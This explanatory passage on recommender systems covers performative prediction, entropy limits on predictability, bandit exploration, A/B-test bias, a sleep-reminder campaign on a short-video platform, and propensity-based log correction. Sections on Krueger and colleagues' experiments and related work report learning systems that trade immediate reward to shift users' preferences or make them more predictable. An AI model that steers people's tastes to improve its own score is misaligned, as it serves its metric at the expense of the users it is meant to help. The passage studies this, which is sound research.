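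Ordinary retraining would not find this solution. If the platform starts with a prediction of 0 and repeatedly sets p to the latest click rate, its predictions rise to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, approaching 0.4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the model at this end point performatively stable, because no other model better fits the data that results from deploying it. They give conditions under which retraining converges to a single stable model, chiefly that people's behaviour does not respond too strongly to changes in the model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss after deployment, and in this example it predicts 0. A platform that only retrains can therefore change people's behaviour a good deal without ever selecting a model for that effect.

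To select a model for its steering, a platform has to compare models by what happens after deployment, for instance through A/B tests. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, prove that a firm's gain from doing this instead of training on past data is at most

4 × L × P.

P is the firm's performative power, the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by its choice of model. L measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. A firm with little influence over its users therefore has little to gain from steering them. The limit on this gain is much less informative for a powerful firm. In the video example, the platform could raise the click rate from 0.4 to 0.7, so P is at least 0.3. With L equal to 1, the limit is at least 1.2, while the actual gain is 0.04.

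A platform can steer users without changing their preferences. In the example, it changes only the video's place on the page. Hardt and colleagues propose estimating a platform's power from how much an item's position affects the number of people who view it. This is also a measure of power over behaviour.

### How the training setup matters

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that systems that optimize over a long horizon have a direct incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites Evans and Kasirzadeh on a runaway loop in which recommendations gradually change the user's preferences. In the forum discussion, the user Flodorner pointed out that Facebook had tried deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, although it was unclear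 whether a method without planning would have worked as well.

The incentive can also affect systems that nobody designed to plan ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike call an incentive present if acting on it would improve the system's score, revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system does act on it. An ordinary click predictor might do better with more predictable users, so the incentive is present, but its training may never reveal it.

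The researchers built two simple tests in which any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero. Predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected squared error in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, this prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by 1 in the next round. A learner that ignores its effect on the future should still predict zero for both.

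The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The learners' task was to maximize only the current reward, so they should have defected.

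The basic learners passed both tests. The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often gave up immediate performance for later gains, even though each was still trained only on immediate performance. The replacement step compared learners on results that included the later gains, so it kept the learners that happened to produce them.

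A company that runs A/B tests and keeps the winning version resembles this outer process, which supports Russell's endnote. But the resemblance depends on how long the tests run and on whether each version keeps the same users long enough for changes in them to affect its results. A two-week test can reward only those changes in users that improve a version's results within two weeks.

An outer process is not always necessary. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time with no selection among learners and no weight on future rewards. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation was mostly followed by a reward of 0 and defection by −0.5, which led it to overestimate the value of cooperating. The other two runs passed the test. Russell's statement that bandits and reinforcement learning "will have this effect" is therefore too strong for systems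 that maximize only immediate reward, but such systems are not reliably safe either.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a reader an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers used the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and typically only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps.

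More accurate recommenders might cause more drift regardless of how they were trained, so the researchers also compared systems at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training produced more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, and less below it. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive. The simulation is not evidence that real readers' interests drift this way, because the researchers built the drift into it.

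They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. On a platform, this would be like regularly moving users between competing versions of the recommender. Context swapping greatly reduced the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation, so a remedy that passes a simple test may not work on a platform.

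### Predictable users who rarely click

More predictable users do not always generate more revenue, although Russell infers revenue from predictability. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If a user clicks on 2% of what they see, each response has an entropy of 0.14 bits. If they click half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. The first user is much more predictable, because a constant guess of "no click" is right 98% of the time, but is worth less to a platform that earns money from clicks. A user who clicks 98% of the time also has an entropy of 0.14 bits, so entropy alone does not distinguish users who click often from those who rarely click.

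In the video example, the most accurate model halves the click rate, from 40% to 20%. If the basic click rate were 30% instead of 20%, the most accurate model would predict 1 and raise clicks to 80%. So a system that optimized only for accuracy would push people towards whichever extreme was easier to reach. Jiang and colleagues' Optimal Oracle drove many interests so low that the user almost never clicked, which made the user predictable but unprofitable.

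Predictability is more useful to a platform when it concerns which item a person wants. Suppose a page has room for one item, there are eight categories, and Ana clicks only if the item belongs to the category she wants at that moment. If she wants each category equally often, the platform gets a click 12.5% of the time. If it could change her tastes so that she wanted one category 65% of the time, it could always show that category and get a click 65% of the time. This is the situation Russell has in mind. But a page with room for all eight categories would get a click every time, whatever her tastes, so the platform would gain nothing by changing them. The incentive to change a person's tastes therefore depends on both how few items the page can show and how varied the person's interests are.

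### Entropy and the best possible guess

The table compares Ana's two patterns with the pattern of a third user, who splits their choices evenly among three categories. The last column gives the chance that a list of the three most likely categories includes the one the user wants.

| Choices among eight categories | Entropy | Best single guess | Best three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% each | 3 bits | 12.5% | 37.5% |
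| 65% for one, 5% for each other | 1.92 bits | 65% | 75% |
| One third for each of three | 1.58 bits | 33% | 100% |

Entropy alone doesn't determine how often the best guess is right. The third user has lower entropy than the second but is harder to predict with a single guess. However, the third user would be easier to serve on a platform that shows three items.

What entropy does provide is an upper limit. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, explain how to derive it from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory. If a person chooses among C options with entropy S, no method can be right more often than the value Π that solves

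S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(C − 1).

The derivation fixes the probability of the most likely option and spreads the rest evenly over the others, which gives the highest entropy possible for that probability. With an entropy of 1.92 bits and eight options, the limit is 65%. The second user reaches this limit because the other seven categories are equally likely. The third user's limit is 73%, more than twice the actual figure of 33%.

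The order of choices also matters. Someone who strictly alternates between news and sport has an entropy of 1 bit if we count only how often they choose each, but their next choice is certain once we know their last. Song and colleagues therefore used a method from data compression that estimates entropy from how often stretches of a sequence repeat. They applied it to mobile phone records and found that people's next location could in principle be predicted up to 93% of the time.

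*Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to clicks and purchases. It also extends the formula to lists of several items, using data on many users to estimate the relative probabilities of the most likely items. As printed in both papers, the compression formula uses natural logarithms, while the limit uses base 2. Combining them without converting would understate entropy by about 31% and make people look too predictable. For the second user in the table, this error would raise the limit from 65% to 79%.

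These limits describe behaviour under the conditions in which it was recorded. If a page offers only two of the eight categories, a person's choices from it can have at most 1 bit of entropy, however varied their interests are. Low entropy in a recommender's log may therefore reflect a narrow page, so the resulting limit is not a fixed property of the user.

### New readers of a Japanese newspaper

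A fall in entropy is difficult to interpret, as a study of the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei shows. *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,037 people who had joined Nikkei's online service in May 2017. It clustered articles by how much their readerships overlapped, then used entropy to measure how widely each person's reading was spread across the clusters. Average entropy fell by about 14%, from 0.718 in 1–10 June to 0.619 in 6–15 July. The fall was statistically significant, but 355 people's reading became more varied.

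Nikkei had no recommendation system at the time, so one can't have caused the fall. The study also had no control group, so several other explanations are possible. New subscribers may look around at first and then settle into a routine, or the news in July may have had fewer major topics.

The measurement could also have contributed. Fewer articles from later dates belonged to any cluster, because readers had less time to find them. Sonoda and colleagues avoided the final weeks for this reason, but a smaller shortage in July could still matter. For example, someone who divides their reading evenly between two clusters has an entropy of 1 bit. If the data contain only two of their articles, both come from the same cluster half the time, so the measured entropy averages 0.5 bits.

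The researchers also simulated readers for 45 days with different ways of presenting articles. Interests started with an average entropy of 3.63.

| Presentation | Final entropy |
|---|---|
| Articles similar to those already read | 1.21 |
| No recommender, limited selection | 1.50 |
| No recommender, all 5,000 articles | 2.54 |
| Collaborative filtering | 2.80 |

In the model, collaborative filtering narrowed interests less than having no recommender did, while content-based recommendations narrowed them most. But the model assumes that reading strengthens a person's main interests more than their minor ones, which makes some narrowing almost inevitable. Sonoda and colleagues consider the model valid because entropy also fell among the real readers, but only the direction of the change matches, not its size. Nikkei's service should lie between the model's two versions without a recommender,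 where entropy fell by 30% and 59%, yet it fell by only 14% in the real data.

Spotify's podcast experiment is better evidence on whether personalization narrows people's choices, because it had a control group. But Russell's claim is about how accurately a model can predict what people will choose next, and neither study measured that.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A recommender's predictions could improve for several reasons. The system may know its users better, their preferences may have shifted, or they may have picked up habits from it that raise its score. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that these causes are hard to tell apart when a system keeps learning. On the forum, zdgroff suggested giving a recommender to one group but not another, then placing both in the same environment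 to see whether the first had become more predictable.

A fuller experiment would first offer everyone the same varied selection and record their choices. For several months, one group would use a personalized recommender, while a comparison group saw a varied selection that did not depend on their behaviour. Both groups would then choose again from identical pages. The researchers would test how well the operator's existing model predicted these choices, then test a new model trained on the same number of choices per person in each group, all made on the identical pages.

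The table shows an invented result, assuming that the two groups were equally predictable at the start.

| Test | Personalized group | Comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own page, operator's model | 60% correct | 40% correct | 20 points |
| Identical pages, operator's model | 50% correct | 40% correct | 10 points |
| Identical pages, new model with equal data | 43% correct | 40% correct | 3 points |

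Showing everyone identical pages removes the effect of narrowed exposure, which accounts for 10 points of the original gap. Equalizing the operator's data on each group removes another 7 points, which came from its better information about the personalized group. The remaining 3 points reflect a change in the people themselves.

Even that change may not be a change in preferences. A recommender may have introduced someone to a channel they would always have liked, and zdgroff acknowledged that the simpler experiment could not rule this out. Testing both groups on new items with the same descriptions would reduce the difference in knowledge. Repeating the test some weeks later would help separate lasting tastes from habits that fade. The researchers could also compare what people say they want with what they choose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests, for example, that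 Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook over the next month.

As reallyeli objected, such an experiment still would not show why the system had changed people. To find out, researchers would need another personalized group, whose recommender used the same kind of model and data but learned only to predict the next click. The operator would need to have selected the first group's recommender for the clicks it got over several months. If the two systems were equally accurate at the start and the first later changed its users more, selection for long-term clicks would be the likely cause. If both changed their users equally, reallyeli's explanation would be enough. Researchers should record clicks separately from predictability throughout, since a recommender that bored its users could make them very easy to predict.

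## Exploration: showing items to learn about them

A recommender that always shows its highest-scoring items may never correct the score of an item it has rated too low. Exploration means showing items that do not currently score highest in order to learn about them. Live tests suggest that exploration works well when the system concentrates it on promising items, but that choosing items purely at random reduces clicks. Exploration also helps a platform predict what people will watch, which does not always benefit them. On a Chinese short-video platform, a campaign of videos urging people to sleep increased late-night use by 14.75%. The researchers attribute the increase to the recommender learning from the campaign what else these people would stay up to watch.

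### How a greedy recommender stays wrong

A greedy recommender always shows the item with the highest estimated click rate. Suppose it has two videos, and viewers click on A 3% of the time and on B 5% of the time. It starts by showing each video 20 times. There is a 36% chance that B gets no clicks and a 46% chance that A gets at least one, so both happen in about one run in six. In those runs, B's estimated click rate is zero and A's stays above zero however rarely people click, so the recommender never shows B again.

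The opposite error corrects itself. If A has a lucky start, the system keeps showing it, and the estimate for A falls towards 3%. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates, and retraining alone doesn't fix them.

Regret is the reward a system loses by not always showing the best item. In this example, the system loses 0.02 clicks per impression, or 2,000 clicks over 100,000 impressions. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) explain in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that a greedy system's expected regret grows in proportion to time. With the right amount of exploration, it grows only with the logarithm of time.

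### Three bandit algorithms

The three standard bandit algorithms all use n, the number of times the system has shown an item, and y, the number of clicks on it. Suppose A now has 27 clicks from 900 impressions (3%) and B has 2 from 100 (2%), although B's true rate is still 5%.

**Epsilon-greedy** picks an item at random with a small probability ε and otherwise behaves like the greedy system:

with probability ε, show a random item; otherwise, show the item with the highest y/n.

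With ε at 0.1 and two videos, B has a 5% chance of being shown at each impression. Over the next 2,000 impressions, it gets about 100 more showings and five more clicks, which raises its estimated click rate to 3.5%. The system then normally shows B. But it continues to give A 5% of the impressions forever, so regret still grows in proportion to time, though more slowly.

Li and colleagues analyse a version in which ε shrinks as a constant C divided by the number of impressions so far. With C at 100, the system makes about 560 random choices in the first 10,000 impressions and only about 460 in the next 990,000. But their guarantee of logarithmic regret requires a much larger C. For two videos whose click rates differ by 0.02, C must be at least 80,000, so the first 80,000 choices would be random.

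**Upper confidence bound** (UCB) algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and show the item with the highest total:

score = y/n + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the total number of impressions for all items. An item with no impressions has an infinite bonus, so it goes first. In the example, A scores 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15 and B scores 0.02 + 0.37 = 0.39, so the system shows B. Even if B's estimate stayed at 2%, the system would show it about 670 times in a row before A's score was higher. This formula is designed for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, so its bonus is very large next to click rates of a few percent.

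**Thompson sampling** represents the uncertainty about each click rate as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates from 0 to 1. The curve has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 1 if the system knows nothing about the item. For each request, the system

1. draws one click rate at random from each item's distribution;
2. shows the item with the highest draw;
3. adds 1 to that item's a after a click, or 1 to its b after no click.

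A now has a Beta(28, 874) distribution, which is narrow and centred near 3%. B has Beta(3, 99), which has almost the same average but is about three times as wide. B gets the higher draw about 40% of the time. As B's impressions accumulate, its distribution narrows around 5%, and A gets the higher draw less often.

| Algorithm | Chance that B gets the next impression | What reduces exploration |
|---|---|---|
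| Greedy | 0% | There is none |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | The operator lowers ε |
| UCB | 100% | The bonus shrinks as n grows |
| Thompson sampling | About 40% | The distributions narrow |

On a large platform, many people open the app before the log records the latest clicks. UCB would show them all the same item until the log updates, while Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for each person. Google engineers chose Thompson sampling over UCB for this reason, as Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits*.

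### What exploration costs

Random exploration gives each item in a large catalogue very few impressions. Suppose a platform with 1,000 items uses 5% of its 100,000 impressions to show randomly chosen items. Each item then gets an average of five exploratory impressions. At a click rate of 2%, that is an average of 0.1 clicks per item, and about 90% of items get none. An item with twice that click rate still has an 82% chance of getting no clicks, so five impressions provide almost no evidence about which items are better.

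Estimating a 2% click rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 impressions. Doing this for 1,000 items takes 750,000 exploratory impressions, or 15 million impressions in total if 5% are used for exploration. If people click on 4% of ordinary recommendations and 2% of random ones, replacing 5% of ordinary recommendations with random items reduces total clicks by 2.5%.

Users may barely notice a little exploration. *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* reports a behavioural study that varied the number of exploratory items in recommendations to over 600 people. A moderate number had little effect on short-term satisfaction, and the effect did not grow in proportion to the number. Showing items at random also lets the operator correct the log, because the probability of each showing is known.

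A system can also start from a better guess of a new item's success rate. Han and colleagues use the average success rate of similar past items, and weight it as if it came from a chosen number of impressions. If similar items had a 2% success rate and the weight is 100, a new item starts at Beta(2, 98). After five impressions without a click, its average estimate is 1.9%. An item that started at Beta(1, 1) would have an average estimate of 14% after the same five impressions, so the system would waste many more impressions on it.

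### Live tests of exploration

Han and colleagues tested exploration on a smaller problem, choosing thumbnails for short videos whose creators had not provided one. The system extracts fewer than ten candidate frames from each video and uses Thompson sampling to choose among them after the ranker has picked the video. The control group saw a fixed frame from the middle. After several weeks, the researchers compared the groups over the latest seven days. "Satisfied" in the table refers to Google's internal measures, which account for long viewing and actions such as likes.

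| Choice of frame | Satisfied click-through rate | Satisfied engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | +1.72% | +3.23% |
| Random | −0.86% | −0.97% |

Both versions showed people a variety of frames, but only Thompson sampling used the responses to choose later ones. Its advantage grew during the test as it explored less and showed the best-performing frames more often. Two later changes, starting from better guesses and giving more weight to recent responses, added 0.11% to the click-through rate, mostly through new uploads. The test shows that a bandit can work on billions of videos, but each video had only a few candidate frames, so the test avoided the main difficulty of exploring a catalogue.

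Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, explored the catalogue itself on a Google platform with billions of users. They aimed for "user exploration", which means helping people discover new interests as well as improving the system's estimates. The recommender used reinforcement learning to select hundreds of candidates from 10 million items, and a separate system ranked them.

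In one test, the researchers rewarded the recommender for spreading its choices more evenly over all items. Variety increased, but users' overall enjoyment, as the platform measures it, did not improve significantly, and it fell slightly at the stronger of two settings. In another test, they quadrupled the reward when a user responded well to an item on a topic they had not touched in the past week. Enjoyment rose significantly over six weeks. Users also engaged with more topics each week than the control group, and the gap widened over time.

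Offline, the two methods produced almost the same variety of topics (0.861 and 0.860 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the share of recommendations that were both new to the user and welcome fell from 3.7% to 3.3% with the even spread and rose to 4.4% with the multiplied reward, so variety alone was not enough to make unfamiliar items suit people. However, the multiplied reward gives the recommender direct credit for getting people to respond to new topics, so some increase in the number of topics was to be expected.

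A third test, lasting two weeks, marked such discoveries with a flag in each user's history. People returned on more days, and casual users, who had been active on one to four of the previous 14 days, more often moved into the platform's more active "core" group. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of better long-term experience, though it is also just greater use of the platform.

*NEXT* (2026) added an exploratory source of candidates to a short-video recommender with about 100 million users. A model that processes images and text selected videos that would follow sensibly from what a person had watched, even if few people had watched them in that order. Over several weeks, watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. The two increases are almost equal, so people may have seen more videos just because they watched for longer. The gain could also come from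 better matching rather than exploration.

Tests like these are still uncommon. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias in a live system or over repeated rounds of retraining. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, not fairness. Stoecker and colleagues also cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests that ignored model updates. Such tests cannot measure the main benefit of exploration, a better model after the next update.

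### When an A/B test picks the wrong system

Ordinary A/B tests often show that exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it. One reason is that both groups usually share their training data. Only the group with exploration loses engagement to the exploratory items, but both groups benefit from what the system learns.

Suppose people click on 4% of recommendations when the system doesn't explore. In a test, half the users then get random items for 5% of their recommendations. People click on 2% of the random items, and the resulting data raises the click rate on all other recommendations, in both groups, to 4.4%. The exploring group's click rate is 0.95 × 4.4% + 0.05 × 2% = 4.28%, which is 0.12 percentage points lower than the greedy group's 4.4%. But if the platform makes everyone greedy, the useful data stops coming in, and the click rate eventually returns to 4%. Exploration therefore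 gave the exploring group a click rate 0.28 points higher than it would have had without any exploration, even though the test made exploration look harmful.

Li and colleagues prove a strong version of this result. When a greedy algorithm shares data with epsilon-greedy or UCB, its expected regret stays below a constant instead of growing in proportion to time. The exploring algorithm's regret continues to grow, so on average the test makes the greedy algorithm look better, although it would be much worse on its own. In their analysis, the test ranks the two algorithms correctly when the worse one is worse because it explores too much. A platform can check for the problem by gradually moving more users to the apparent winner. If overall performance falls, the winner was probably relying on the other group's exploration.

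*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of such leakage on a real platform. It analysed an experiment that promoted recently published content in randomly chosen countries and left the algorithm unchanged in the control countries. People in the control countries engaged more with the promoted content if their country's viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries before the experiment. We would expect this if data from the treated countries influenced the control group's recommendations, but countries with similar viewing may also follow the same trends for other reasons.

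Training each algorithm only on its own group's data removes the leak but leaves both with less data. If the treatment group is small, the lack of data hurts its algorithm's performance more, which creates a new bias. A stricter design divides the items as well as the users, so treated users see only treated items. Exploration then adds to the well-understood items for only one group, but each group has a smaller catalogue. Brennan and colleagues also simulated assigning whole clusters of similar users to one algorithm. All three designs reduced the bias, but none eliminated its causes without some drawback. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead keeps the shared data and weights each record by the estimated probability that it would have appeared under each algorithm.

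### Sleep reminders on a short-video platform

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign that may have accidentally made a recommender explore. One of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform has more than 400 million daily users, who on average get about 400 videos and spend 1.8 hours on the app each day.

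The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to the clips' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus made a clip more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. It ended for each user as soon as one clip had appeared in their feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 control users. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time in total. For someone who uses the app 1.8 hours a day, the total increase would be about two and a half minutes a day.

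These averages include treated users who never received a clip. If the clips caused the whole effect, people who received one because of the bonus increased their late-night use by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's. The increase is smaller relative to their own habits, since people who open the app at 2 a.m. already use it more at night than the average user.

The table shows the effects by week. Luo and colleagues calculated them from weekly totals, which gives slightly lower figures for the campaign itself.

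| Outcome | Campaign | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +4.9% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear effect |

The increase in late-night use was statistically clear in all eight weeks after the campaign. The evidence for an increase in total use is weaker, because it was significant at the usual 5% level only in weeks three to five.

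### Forced exploration and its rivals

Luo and colleagues propose that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it got little data that could correct the estimate. The bonus forced it to explore, and the users' responses changed its later recommendations.

Their model adds a threshold, because changing a recommendation policy is costly. The system combines its old estimate with the new evidence:

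new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true interest,

where ω is larger when the evidence is more informative. Suppose the old estimate is 0.2, the true interest is 0.6, and the system changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves by more than 0.1. Routine data with ω at 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.24, and nothing changes. Campaign data with ω at 0.5 moves it to 0.4, so the system starts recommending more of this content and continues after the bonus ends.

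Late-night use stayed higher for eight weeks, and the mix of recommended videos changed. A simple novelty effect should have centred on the reminders and faded when they disappeared. Games made up about 4.07% of treated users' recommendations after the campaign, compared with 3.92% in the control group, while news and books lost share. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change.

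The researchers also considered whether the clips had worked as advertising for celebrities, which should have made people more willing to watch celebrity content and related videos when these appeared. But people watched a larger share of what they were shown in almost every category, and the increase had no clear link to how closely a category was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category.

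This evidence makes novelty unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it does not show that forced exploration caused it. Each treated user got at most one boosted clip, out of roughly 3,200 videos over the eight days. One clip cannot fill several extra minutes a day, so either the recommender learned a lot from very little data or people reacted to the clip in some other way. Celebrity content also gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games at 3.9%, although the model is about celebrity content.

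Habit is another possibility. If the campaign got some people to stay up later and they kept doing so, the recommender would have received more late-night data and adapted to it. Luo and colleagues reject habit because people acting out of habit should repeat their old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of what they watch. But people may watch more games and less news at 2 a.m. than at noon, in which case staying up later would by itself change the mix.

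Their model also predicts the largest changes among users who had received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had most to learn about them. The share of celebrity content rose most in these groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences from the other groups were not statistically significant.

A direct test would give two groups the same reminders but exclude one group's responses from training. If late-night use rose only in the group whose responses were included, the recommender's learning would be the cause. The existing experiment may also understate the effect, because the control group's recommendations came partly from the same models.

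### Better predictions and the user's interest

If Luo and colleagues are right, exploration worked as intended: new data corrected the recommender's mistaken model of its users, and people watched more of what it recommended. Someone who works night shifts and enjoys games may well have been better off. But the campaign was supposed to help people stop watching, and a more accurate model of what would hold their attention made that harder. The study did not measure sleep or well-being, so it cannot show how many people were worse off.

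The reminders may have helped people who had not used the app between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before the campaign. Among them, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but this difference was only marginally significant.

Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover unmet demand, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of a sleep reminder. Exploration can also work against users when their tastes respond to exposure. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a little exploration speeds up degeneracy by revealing the most reinforcing items.

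The choice of reward determines which of these effects a platform gets. Suppose a bedtime reminder leads 30% of late-night viewers to close the app within five minutes, while a game clip leads 5% to do so. A bandit that counts continued viewing as success will soon stop showing the reminder. If the platform instead counts closing the app as success during those hours, the same algorithm will show the reminder and try others that might work better. Without exploration, a platform that wanted to help people sleep would have no good way to find out which reminders work.

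## Correcting logged data with propensities

An operator that randomizes some of its recommendations knows each item's propensity, the probability that the system showed it to a given user, and can use it to correct the log. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides each logged response by its propensity, so a click on a rarely shown item counts for more. In tests on ratings, IPS reduced prediction error by 9% on one dataset and by almost half on another. At YouTube, it brought many more rarely recommended videos into consideration but did not detectably change how long people watched. IPS fails for items the system never showed, and it cannot undo a change in what people like.

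### Clicks divided by propensities

Suppose that at each of 1,000 impressions, a system shows item A with probability 0.9 and item B with probability 0.1. It shows A 900 times and gets 270 clicks, and shows B 100 times and gets 40 clicks. Raw clicks favour A by almost seven to one. IPS instead estimates the click rate each item would have had if the system had shown it every time:

estimate = (1/N) × sum over the item's clicks of 1/propensity,

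where N is the number of impressions. A's clicks count for 270/0.9 = 300, which gives 0.30. B's count for 40/0.1 = 400, which gives 0.40.

To see why this works, take a single impression. Let y be 1 if the user would click on the item when shown it, and 0 if not. With probability p the system shows the item and the log contributes y/p. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The expected contribution is

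p × (y/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = y.

The propensity cancels out, provided it isn't zero. The estimate averaged over all impressions is therefore unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the system repeated its random choices many times. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) note in *Recommendations as Treatments* that this holds even if the system's choices for different users depend on one another.

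In this example, dividing B's 40 clicks by its 100 showings also gives 0.40, because the propensity was the same for everyone. The simple click rate is too high when a system shows an item mainly to people who like it. Suppose half of 1,000 impressions go to horror fans, who click on a certain film 60% of the time, and half to other people, who click 10% of the time. If the system showed the film to everyone, its click rate would be 35%. But the system shows it to fans with probability 0.9 and to others with probability 0.1, so the log has 270 clicks from 450 showings to fans and 5 clicks from 50 showings to others. The simple click rate is 275/500, or 55%. IPS gives (270/0.9 + 5/0.1)/1,000, or 35%.

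An operator can also use the log to test a new recommender before deploying it. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the standard formula, which weights each response by the new system's probability of showing the item divided by the old system's. For a recommender that would show B 80% of the time and A 20%, the estimated response rate is (270 × 0.2/0.9 + 40 × 0.8/0.1)/1,000 = 0.38. For training, the operator multiplies each example's prediction error by 1/p and fits the model as usual.

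### When one click counts for too much

One more click on B would raise its estimate by 0.01, while one more click on A would raise A's by only about 0.001. The standard error is about 0.06 for B and 0.016 for A, so B's lead of 0.10 could well be due to chance. If B's propensity were 0.001, the system would show it about once in 1,000 impressions, and if that one impression got a click, B's estimated click rate would be 100%.

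Clipping reduces variance by capping the weight 1/p. A cap of 5 halves the standard error for B, but it also halves the estimate to 0.20, which ranks B below A. Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights of all the item's showings instead of by N. If the system shows B more often than expected, the extra showings raise both the numerator and the denominator. Self-normalization adds a small bias but usually makes the estimate more stable.

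Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction q of the click rate and uses the log to correct it:

estimate = q + (1/N) × sum over the item's showings of (click − q)/p,

where "click" is 1 or 0. Only the prediction errors get large weights, so a good model reduces the variance.

The table applies these estimators to item B, using a model that predicts 0.35. In the third column, B is shown 120 times by chance. In the last column, B is shown 100 times and clicked 40 times, but the operator wrongly believes its propensity was 0.2.

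| Estimator | 100 showings, 40 clicks | 120 showings, 48 clicks | Wrong propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| IPS, weights capped at 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Self-normalized | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.375 |

The self-normalized estimate is unaffected by the wrong propensity only because the error is the same for every showing. It would be off if the operator's propensities were too high for horror fans and too low for everyone else. The doubly robust estimate is off by the product of two errors. The model is 0.05 too low, and the wrong propensity removes half of the correction, so the estimate is 0.025 too low. If either error were zero, the estimate would be right on average.

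### Ratings that people chose to give

Schnabel and colleagues use "propensity" more broadly, to mean the probability that the data contain a user's rating of an item. This probability depends on the user as well as the system, since people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like.

Schnabel and colleagues first tested IPS on a table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films. They filled the gaps by matrix factorization and treated the completed table as the true ratings. They then revealed about 5% of it, with four- and five-star ratings four times as likely to appear as three-star ratings and 64 times as likely as one-star ratings. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Averaging over only the revealed ratings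 gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the much worse predictions look better. With IPS, they recovered both true values.

They also trained matrix factorization on two real datasets that included ratings of randomly chosen items for testing.

| | Yahoo songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 15,400 | 290 |
| Training ratings | Over 300,000, on songs people chose | 24 per person, on coats they had explored |
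| Test ratings | 10 random songs from each of 5,400 users | 16 random coats per person |
| Squared error, uncorrected | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Squared error, IPS | 0.989 | 1.093 |

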